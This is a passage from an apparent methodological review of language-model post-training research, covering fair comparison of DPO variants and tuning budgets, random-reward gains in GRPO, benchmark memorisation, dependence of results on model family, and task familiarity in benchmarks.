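The source of the error is uncertain for two of the other methods, ReLIFT and HPT. ReLIFT's SFT run used an affected package, but its team hasn't released the exact configuration, and the HPT paper gives few details of its SFT. Prefix-RFT took its SFT scores from the LUFFY paper, so the gains over SFT that these two papers report rely on the same faulty run and aren't independent findings.

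### Nineteen variants of DPO

DPO has so many proposed successors that some of the published gains are probably due to weak comparisons. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images by training one network to make fakes and another to spot them, are a precedent. Lucic and colleagues compared many GAN variants in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018). According to Li's account of the study, most variants did not significantly outperform the original under controlled conditions, despite hundreds of papers claiming improvements.

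Li wanted to know whether the same was true of DPO. The study, whose software is called OXRL, changes the loss while keeping the training code, optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same. It compares 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li trained each version five times, with different seeds, on problems from the GSM8K training set. DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and SimPO came last at 38.2%.

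After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. But this is weak evidence that the variants are equally good. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. A variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test, so a real improvement of 3 points would probably have gone undetected. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect a difference of 1 point, which is inconsistent with that spread. The five runs also may not have been fully independent, because of a seeding bug.

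The ranking of methods also changed with model size. The table gives GSM8K scores for the five methods that Li ran at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. IPO and KTO are variants of DPO, and KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of on pairs of answers.

| Method | 1.5B, strict extraction | 7B, strict extraction | 7B, flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
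| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict extraction, the order almost completely reverses. Under flexible extraction, DPO comes first at 7 billion parameters, SimPO comes only fourth, and SFT is still last. The ranking therefore changes with size, but less neatly than the headline result suggests.

Li also trained the models differently, updating all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the 7-billion-parameter one. Full training and LoRA gave similar scores at 3 billion parameters, which Li takes as evidence that size caused the reversal. But that check used strict scores from the model that so often answered in the wrong format, so it could easily have missed a difference in mathematical ability.

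A method's large lead on one task can nearly disappear on others. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best method on GSM8K was SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which scored 58.0%, 19.3 points above the worst method. On the harder MATH problems, the same trained models were only 0.54 points apart. Their average scores on three tests of science and common sense differed by at most 0.47 points, and every method stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model. At 7 billion parameters, the spread was 9.4 points on GSM8K but 0.71 points on those three tests.

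Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But all the training data came from GSM8K, so there was little reason to expect large changes on science or common-sense tasks. A method trained on broad conversation data might behave differently. SimPO's low score also accounts for much of the 19.3-point spread, which falls to 8.9 points without it, and there is good reason to doubt that SimPO was tested fairly.

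### Identical settings are not equal tuning

Li ran SimPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but the $\beta$ listed for SimPO is at least 20 times smaller than recommended.

Giving DPO and SimPO the same $\beta$ is not a fair comparison, because $\beta$ has a very different effect in each. DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a sum over all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 in DPO, which is a common choice, is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 20 applied to the average.

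The consequences can be worked out from SimPO's loss. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)$, and the preferred answer clears the target margin when

$$
\Delta = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}
$$

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 1.4, which gives a target of 0.56. To meet it, the preferred answer's tokens must be, on a geometric average, about 1.75 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Li's settings give a target of 5, which requires them to be about 148 times as likely.

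Each pair's effect on the model's update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$. As $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 1, this factor falls from 0.80 to 0.25 with the settings for Llama, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's. Li's settings therefore keep training the model almost as strongly on pairs it already ranks correctly. This could well have damaged the small model, though the 7-billion-parameter model improved with the same settings. Rerunning SimPO on the small model with the recommended values would show how much of its 11.5-point deficit against DPO is due to the settings.

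SFT's place in the ranking is uncertain for a different reason. It was trained on the correct solutions supplied with GSM8K, while the preference methods were trained on pairs of answers that the model had generated itself, so a difference between SFT and DPO could come from the data. The learning rate may also have mattered. Li used $10^{-6}$ for every method, a fifth of the rate that weakened SRFT's baseline. A lower rate may be appropriate here, because SRFT's baseline started from a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one may need gentler training. But a rate that suits DPO won't necessarily suit SFT.

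Li defends fixed settings by arguing that tuning 20 variants separately would take too many runs and that most users rely on defaults anyway. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out which method works best without tuning, provided the settings are the ones a user would find in the original paper. Even then, the result doesn't show which method is best after a proper search.

### How much tuning can change

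The most detailed evidence on DPO's settings comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They took five pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, put each through the same SFT, and then ran DPO with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. One of their measures was an Elo rating, which works as in chess. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the probability that a judge prefers its answer is

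$$
\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}
$$

For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO's best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best version would win about 84% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, or a win rate of 73%. The worst settings left the model below the checkpoint it started from, so a new method that did nothing could beat DPO in this set-up if its inventors were unlucky or careless in choosing DPO's settings. Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per setting, so chance may account for some of the 295 points.

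Copying good settings from elsewhere isn't reliable. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings that they had tried on every model. On chat benchmarks, the two smallest models ranked the settings similarly, and so did the three largest, but the small models' rankings tended to be the reverse of the large models'. When they averaged all their benchmarks, the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

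Changing the preference data had a similar effect. They repeated the nine settings with UltraFeedback in place of their original dataset. The same setting was best on both datasets for the smallest model, but for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on the original data was the worst on UltraFeedback. In the control run that trains DPO on a new method's data, researchers who reuse DPO settings from an older dataset may therefore be comparing their method with DPO at its worst setting.

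The training objective is a poor basis for choosing settings. Choosing the run with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs gave a model about halfway between the best and the worst on average, and for the smallest model it picked the run that was worst at chat. One problem is that $\beta$ is part of the loss, so runs with different values of $\beta$ don't have comparable losses. The losses of DPO and SimPO are even less comparable. The selection has to use scores on the kind of task the method is meant to improve.

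### A fair tuning budget

Meng and colleagues warned in the SimPO paper that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They searched four learning rates for every method, found that the best one differed between methods, and published the ranges they had tried. This is better practice than most, but the searches were unequal. They tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. If they tried every combination, they tested 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

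More trials help in two ways. They make it more likely that the search includes a setting that is really better, and they offer more chances for a lucky score. One can estimate the luck by supposing that all settings are equally good and that scores vary by chance with standard deviation $s$. The expected best score among $N$ trials is then

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = \mu + e_N s, \qquad e_{12} \approx 1.6, \quad e_{48} \approx 2.2
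$$

where $\mu$ is the true score. If $s$ is 1 point, 48 trials give an advantage of about 0.6 points over 12. This is small beside SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain that lead. DPO may have missed a better setting, however. Its lowest $\beta$ was 0.01, the value that Mahadik and colleagues found best at every Qwen3 size on their original data, where it was also the lowest they tried. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should go further.

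In one respect, the SimPO comparison favored DPO, a rival method. Meng and colleagues tested DPO to choose the sampling temperature for the Llama model they had trained themselves, then used that temperature for every method.

A fair budget gives each method the same number of tuning trials, including SFT and any other simple baseline. A method with more settings to choose doesn't get more trials, because being hard to tune is a disadvantage for its users. If one method's runs need much more compute than another's, the researcher can equalise GPU-hours instead of trials, but should report which one was equalised. The first trial for a rival should use the settings its inventors recommend, checked against their paper or code because they are easy to copy wrongly.

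All the methods should also use the same questions for choosing settings, and these must be separate from the final test. If the final test reuses them, the reported result will include any luck that helped the chosen setting score best. Retraining with that setting and new seeds before the final test also removes the luck of the original training run.

The paper should list the range of settings searched for each method, the score of every trial and the settings chosen. A reader can then see whether DPO had three trials and the new method thirty, or whether a rival's best setting was at the edge of its range. Reporting the score at the recommended settings next to the tuned score also helps people who won't tune the method know what to expect.

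Partial runs make this less expensive. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training was already close to the final one for models of up to 4 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.63 at 14 billion, so a team working with larger models should keep several candidates. Suppose it tries 12 settings for each method, stops every run at 30%, finishes the best three and then trains the winner twice more with new seeds. The cost per method is

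$$
12 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.7 + 2 = 7.7
$$

full training runs, compared with 14 if the team completes all 12. The team should set the learning-rate schedule for a full run and pause it, as a short run with its own schedule may rank the settings differently. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues used about 100 GPU-hours per DPO run, so tuning three methods this way would take around 2,300 GPU-hours. A team that can't afford this could give each method three trials instead. The result would be less certain but no less fair.

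Giving a rival method equal tuning won't fix a bug in its code. A search over learning rates, for example, would not have restored the gradients that DeepSpeed dropped. Before tuning, the researcher should try to reproduce the rival's published score in its original set-up. If the result is several points too low, running the same training in a second library can show whether the code is at fault. Logging the size of the gradients also helps. In the faulty SFT runs they were well below those in verl, so comparing the two would have revealed the bug.

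## Repeating the test on different model families

Even a fair comparison with rival methods gives results only for the starting model that the researchers used. In the tests by Limozin and colleagues, SFT followed by reinforcement learning led by 3.8 points on a Qwen model and by 22.2 on a Llama model. A *model family* is a group of models that one developer trained on largely the same pretraining data, usually in several sizes and versions. Gains differ between families because post-training builds on what the model learned in earlier training.

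Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems. The first also has a reliable strategy for the rest but seldom uses it, while the second has no such strategy. Training that happens to make the strategy more common will improve the first model a lot and the second not at all. Someone who tests only the first will credit the alignment method with an ability that came from pretraining.

### Random rewards on ten models

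*Spurious Rewards*, the best-known case of this, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then raises the probability of answers that earned more than the group's average reward and lowers that of the others. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, in points, for runs that used the same source of problems and differed mainly in the rule for giving rewards.

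| Reward | An answer earns it if | Headline gain | Gain after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Incorrect | it matches a wrong answer that the starting model often gives | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| Format | it contains a filled answer box | 13.8 | 22.0 |

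Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet their headline gain is almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The headline gains are for 300 training steps. At 150 steps, the random and format rewards rank in the opposite order (last column). The figures also differ between versions of the paper. Chandak and colleagues quote gains of 16.4 points for the format reward and 24.6 for rewarding incorrect answers, compared with 13.8 and 24.1 in the June 2025 preprint. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still gives 21.4 points for random rewards. All the gains are measured from a starting score of 49.4%, which is probably too low.

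The project trained eight other models in the same way. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly helped, including the reward for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random, incorrect or format rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models did improve when the reward was correct, so the training itself worked on them. Two published methods that use weak rewards, one of which trains on a single example, also produced large gains on Qwen models and often none on other models.

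Rewards that are only partly wrong can also affect model families differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, describes an experiment that flips the reward on a share of the training questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped. A team that tested only the Qwen model could conclude that accurate grading hardly matters.

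The effect seems weaker in models that have already been post-trained. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the random-reward experiment and got marginal gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. *Spurious Rewards* likewise reports minimal gains from nearly all rewards on models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Starting from an instruction-tuned model therefore gives some protection against this illusion. But the Instruct model scored 82.9% on MATH-500 in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which leaves little room for any method to improve it.

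### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. Pretraining data comes largely from the web, where code repositories hold benchmark problems next to their solutions. If a model has memorized the answers but doesn't reliably produce them, training it with even a meaningless reward might make it do so more reliably.

They tested this by cutting each question short and letting the model continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, which is about whether 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power. It then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B invented a different question. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

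| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. Newer Qwen models aren't necessarily safer to test on. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, but no memorisation in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

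The fact that a model has memorised questions doesn't prove that memory produced its gain from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues generated new problems that no model could have seen. Each is a long arithmetic expression built from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on five-step problems and even less on ten-step ones.

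The correct-reward runs had an advantage, because the answers were long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, the reward was essentially

$$
1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)
$$

so an answer of 99.9 when the true value is 100 earns about 0.95. This may have widened the gap between correct and random rewards, though it can't explain why random rewards failed. A more serious difficulty is that the new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as in being new. Competition problems need a choice of approach, while these need many accurate calculations in a row. A habit that random rewards strengthen might help with the first and not the second.

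Yan and colleagues looked for signs of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, the probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to the answers of MATH-500 problems rose, while the probability it assigned to the full text of question and answer fell. Both probabilities fell in Llama and OLMo. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons in the middle layers, Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower the Qwen model's accuracy on benchmarks they considered contaminated.

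MinervaMath, one of those benchmarks, is a problem for the memorisation explanation. They chose it and MATH-500 because spurious rewards changed the scores on these two the most, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath questions in the test above. Either the model has memorised the answers in a form that the completion test misses, or something other than memory raised its score. On LiveMathBench, the small improvement came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

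### A habit of writing code

*Spurious Rewards* instead attributes much of the gain to the model writing code more often. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. The model got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

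The same habit of writing code is harmful in other models. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B wrote code in 98% of its answers and scored 21% with code and 40% without. Llama models used little or no code. To test whether code caused the difference in accuracy, the project forced each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Normal prompt | Forced to begin with Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
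| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 | −19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 | −21.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 21.4 | 18.6 | −2.8 |

Adding one sentence before the answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4%, close to the 65.0% it reached after 150 steps of training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score by nearly 20 points, so even two Qwen2.5 models can have different useful habits.

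Code explains only part of the improvement. When the project rewarded only answers that had a filled answer box and no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. But when it rewarded wrong answers without Python, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before. Almost any reward may also improve the model by making its answers less repetitive.

### Why a coin toss might favour old habits

Random rewards should push each answer up as often as down. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the remaining bias to *clipping*, a limit on GRPO's updates. GRPO may update the model several times on the same answers. Clipping depends on $r$, a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO applies pushes in both directions while $r$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, it ignores pushes that would move $r$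 further away but keeps those that would bring it back.

This limit affects common and rare tokens differently. A token can exceed the upper limit only if its old probability $p$ satisfies

$$
1.2\,p < 1, \qquad \text{or } p < 0.83
$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 can go above 0.6 and then get pulled back down. A token at 0.9 would have to go above 1.08 to get pulled down, which is impossible, but it can still fall below 0.72 and get pulled back up. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely should therefore become more likely, and so should habits made of such tokens.

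Experiments on clipping have given conflicting results. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with clipping, and three ways of removing it did not reproduce the gain in 650 steps. Other runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same settings and found that the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. When runs vary this much, experiments with only a few runs per condition can easily give opposite results.

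Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to matter, since it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a consistent bias accumulates. As a rough guide, the sum of $n$ updates of size 17 in random directions grows like $17\sqrt{n}$, while $n$ updates of size 1 in the same direction add up to $n$. The two are equal after 17², or 289, updates. The runs were long enough for a bias of that size to matter, if it does keep the same direction.

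The evidence about code holds however this dispute is resolved. Forcing the model to start with Python raises its score without any training, so the habit of using code was already there to be amplified.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so few wrong answers get a reward by accident. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, measured from the group average, the correct answers get a total push of $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. The expected amount that random rewards take away from this is

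$$
\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}
$$

In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 3 when 12 are. The smaller loss may explain why stronger models had smoother training runs, but it doesn't explain a gain. The two expressions are equal, so the expected loss is the entire push towards correct answers. On average, random rewards therefore favour neither correct nor wrong answers, however strong the model is, and some other mechanism must produce the improvement.

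Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. With random rewards, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, improved about as much on MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had, so the gains aren't exclusive to Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and may be contaminated, did not improve as much. With harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, while the distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B still did improve.

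Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't account for the gains. The results for the small Qwen model suggest that contamination alone isn't enough. But they note that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the distilled model can't show that gains also occur without contamination. QwQ-32B comes from the Qwen team, so it doesn't add an independent family. Yan and colleagues cite a related study, *Mirage or Method?* (2025), for the point that a close match between model and task can lead to misleading conclusions about reinforcement learning.

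### Identical answers and rewards

A stronger model usually writes better answers during training, so the effect of its own strength is hard to separate from the effect of better training material. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. One was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, keeping the rewards and number of updates the same. The table shows accuracy over 16 runs per row.

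| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference. Better answers also helped both checkpoints, so Chen and colleagues' explanation may be partly right.

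The mean gains can be misleading because one run can account for most of the total. With answers from the end of pretraining, the 16 runs of the mid-training checkpoint gained 72 points in total, but 66.5 of them came from the single run that reached 80%. The other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. The result with mid-training answers depends much less on the best run, since the other 15 still gained nearly 12 points on average.

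A model's starting score was also a poor predictor of how much it would improve with training. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The models can't have memorised the test problems, because the problems were new. But the mid-training data targeted particular tasks, so familiarity with those tasks could explain part of the difference.

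These gains are consistent with the flat OLMo results in *Spurious Rewards*. Mao and colleagues used an easier kind of problem and many more runs, and most of their striking scores are the best of 16 or 32 runs. A researcher who ran random rewards once on OLMo would probably see little improvement.

### Many runs from one starting model

If several groups find gains with a method but all use the same starting model, they may have found the same gain several times, and the method can look better confirmed than it is. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined this with eighteen models, eight trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using various algorithms and training data. Duan sampled 64 answers per problem from each trained model and measured how much its success rate had risen on competition problems that the starting model rarely solved.

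To see whether different runs improved the same problems, Duan split the runs from one starting model into two halves, averaged the gains in each half and calculated the correlation $r$ between the averages. A standard formula then estimates the reliability $R$ of the average over all the runs. Its square root is the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that any prediction of the average gains could be expected to reach:

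$$
R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{R}
$$

The ceiling was about 0.9 for both starting models, counting only runs from unrelated projects, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.68 between the halves. Some of the agreement arose because every gain was measured from the same estimate of the starting score. With separate estimates, the ceilings for the two models were still 0.80 and 0.84.

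On 152 problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, the correlation between their average gains was only 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42). Correcting for noise, by dividing by the two ceilings on those problems (0.90 and 0.91), raises it only to about 0.31, so noise explains little of the drop. Which problems training fixes therefore depends mostly on the starting model.

Duan measured which problems improved, and two models could have the same average gain from quite different problems. The models' limits on answer length also differed greatly (31,744 and 3,072 tokens), which may have lowered the correlation. On the other hand, both are small models derived from Qwen. If fine-tuning on R1's reasoning can change the response this much, shared pretraining doesn't guarantee a similar result.

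### How many families, and which kinds

Gupta and Joshi treat the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question. Memorization probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, and the habit of writing code explains some of it too, but neither explains the OLMo results on new problems. A researcher can act on these results without settling the cause, because under every explanation the gain depends on the starting model.

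*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on diverse models but gives no number. A simple calculation shows what a number can buy. Suppose a method works on a share $q$ of all families and a researcher picks $k$ of them at random. The chance that it works on every one is $q^k$. The smallest share that would still give a perfect record at least 5% of the time is

$$
q = 0.05^{1/k}
$$

If a method succeeds on every family tested, and the families were chosen at random, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of families where it works is 5% for one family, 22% for two, 37% for three and 55% for five. Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a method that works on little more than a third of families. The families tested in practice are less informative than a random sample, because researchers tend to pick popular models and developers train on much of the same web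 text. No practical number of families is enough to support a claim about language models in general. Testing a second family is still very valuable, because one failure is enough to disprove such a claim.

Two families from different developers are a sensible minimum for any claim that goes beyond one model, and three are better. A good set of three for an alignment method would be:

- the instruction-tuned model that most rival papers use, often a Qwen or Llama release, so that others can compare results;
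- an instruction-tuned model from another developer with different pretraining, such as Gemma or Mistral;
- a checkpoint with public training data, such as the SFT version of Olmo 3, so that the researcher can see which habits the data taught.

Testing another size of the same model can show whether a gain holds as models grow, but it doesn't count as testing another family. A math-specialized model and a general-purpose model from the same developer don't count as separate families either, even though they can behave differently. Distilled models such as R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B need particular care because they learned to reason from the same teacher, despite having different pretraining. A method that works on both may depend on that teacher's style.

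Before training, the researcher can run the partial-question test on each candidate model. If one model completes half the test questions from memory and another completes none, a difference in their gains will be hard to interpret. The researcher can also read some of each model's answers, which can reveal a habit such as writing code without executing it. Prompting the model to do this more often then shows how much of the later gain was available without training.

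Each family also needs its own control runs. Training with an established method, such as DPO or RLVR with correct rewards, shows whether the model can improve on the task. If the established method helps and the new one doesn't, the new method has failed on that family. If neither helps, the model may be too weak for the task or too close to the ceiling, and the researcher has learned little about the method. *Spurious Rewards* used correct rewards as this control for OLMo. A placebo run is most useful on the family with the largest gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards gave a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards gave 21.4, so 7.7 points depended on knowing the answers.

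With three families and three models trained in each (one with the new method, one with the established method and one with a placebo), the study needs nine training runs before any tuning or repeats. A team without the resources for this could use smaller models, or run the placebo on only one family, which would reduce the total to seven runs. Every family should get the same number of tuning trials.

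### Wording a claim that holds for one family

A paper that tests a method only on Qwen should name the exact checkpoint, benchmark and comparison model in its claim. For example, the claim could be "Our method raises Qwen3-8B's score on [benchmark] by 6 points over DPO on the same data; we did not test other families." The same experiment wouldn't support the claim "Our method improves reasoning in language models." Both the abstract and the limitations section should mention that only Qwen was tested, since many readers see only the abstract.

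A paper should report results for each model family separately, because readers need to know how the method performs on the family they use. Suppose a method raises Qwen's score by 15 points and Llama's by 1, but lowers Olmo's by 2. The average gain of 4.7 points is not close to any of the three results, and calling the method effective "on two of three families" hides how small the gain on Llama is.

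A researcher who thinks they know why the method works on one family can make a more useful claim by stating the condition a model must meet for the method to help. For example, the method might help only models that already solve a problem in some of their attempts. The researcher can test that claim by choosing one new family that meets the condition and one that doesn't, and predicting both results before training. If the predictions hold, someone with a different model can check whether it meets the condition before training it.

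## Choosing benchmarks and judges

A benchmark can favour the treated model even if the researcher has run every control and repeated the test on several model families. When a program checks the answers, the treated model may score higher because training gave it practice with the question format. A judge model scoring open-ended replies may give higher scores to a style that the treated model learned in training.

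### Familiarity with the task

Task familiarity is the advantage a model gets from training on the kind of task being tested. It differs from contamination, in which the training data contain the test questions themselves. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions will tend to do well on a new multiple-choice test, even if none of that test's questions were in its training data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the size of this advantage with 56 pretrained models. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

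$$
A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r
$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $c$ is the point at which scores start to rise above it. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the gap between them at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and measured the gap again. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the data were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, the data were about 600,000 mathematics problems.

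| Test | Gap before task training (points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | |

The cloze rows show results from tests in which the model isn't given a list of options. The script takes whichever answer is the most likely continuation of the question, according to the model's probabilities. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions came with lettered options. If they had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats, so they were probably just better at multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

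A few training examples of a task may be enough to raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, for examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna's data had 33 examples and its RTE score was 10.6% better than LLaMA's, while Alpaca's data had none and its score was 3.1% better. The two models' data differed in other ways too, so the 33 examples may not account for all of Vicuna's advantage over Alpaca. Such tasks are easy to include by accident. RTE, for example, is in both the instruction collection FLAN and the benchmark SuperGLUE, as Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*. Researchers should therefore search their training data for the types of task in the test, as well as for the test questions.

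### When equal task training erases the gain

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model in a comparison the same task training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 pretrained and instruction-tuned models on 24 benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it.

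To apply the remedy to an alignment method, the researcher puts both the starting model and the treated model through the shared training. If $A(M)$ is model $M$ after that training, the adjusted gain is

$$
G_{\text{adj}} = S(A(M_T),p) - S(A(M_0),p)
$$

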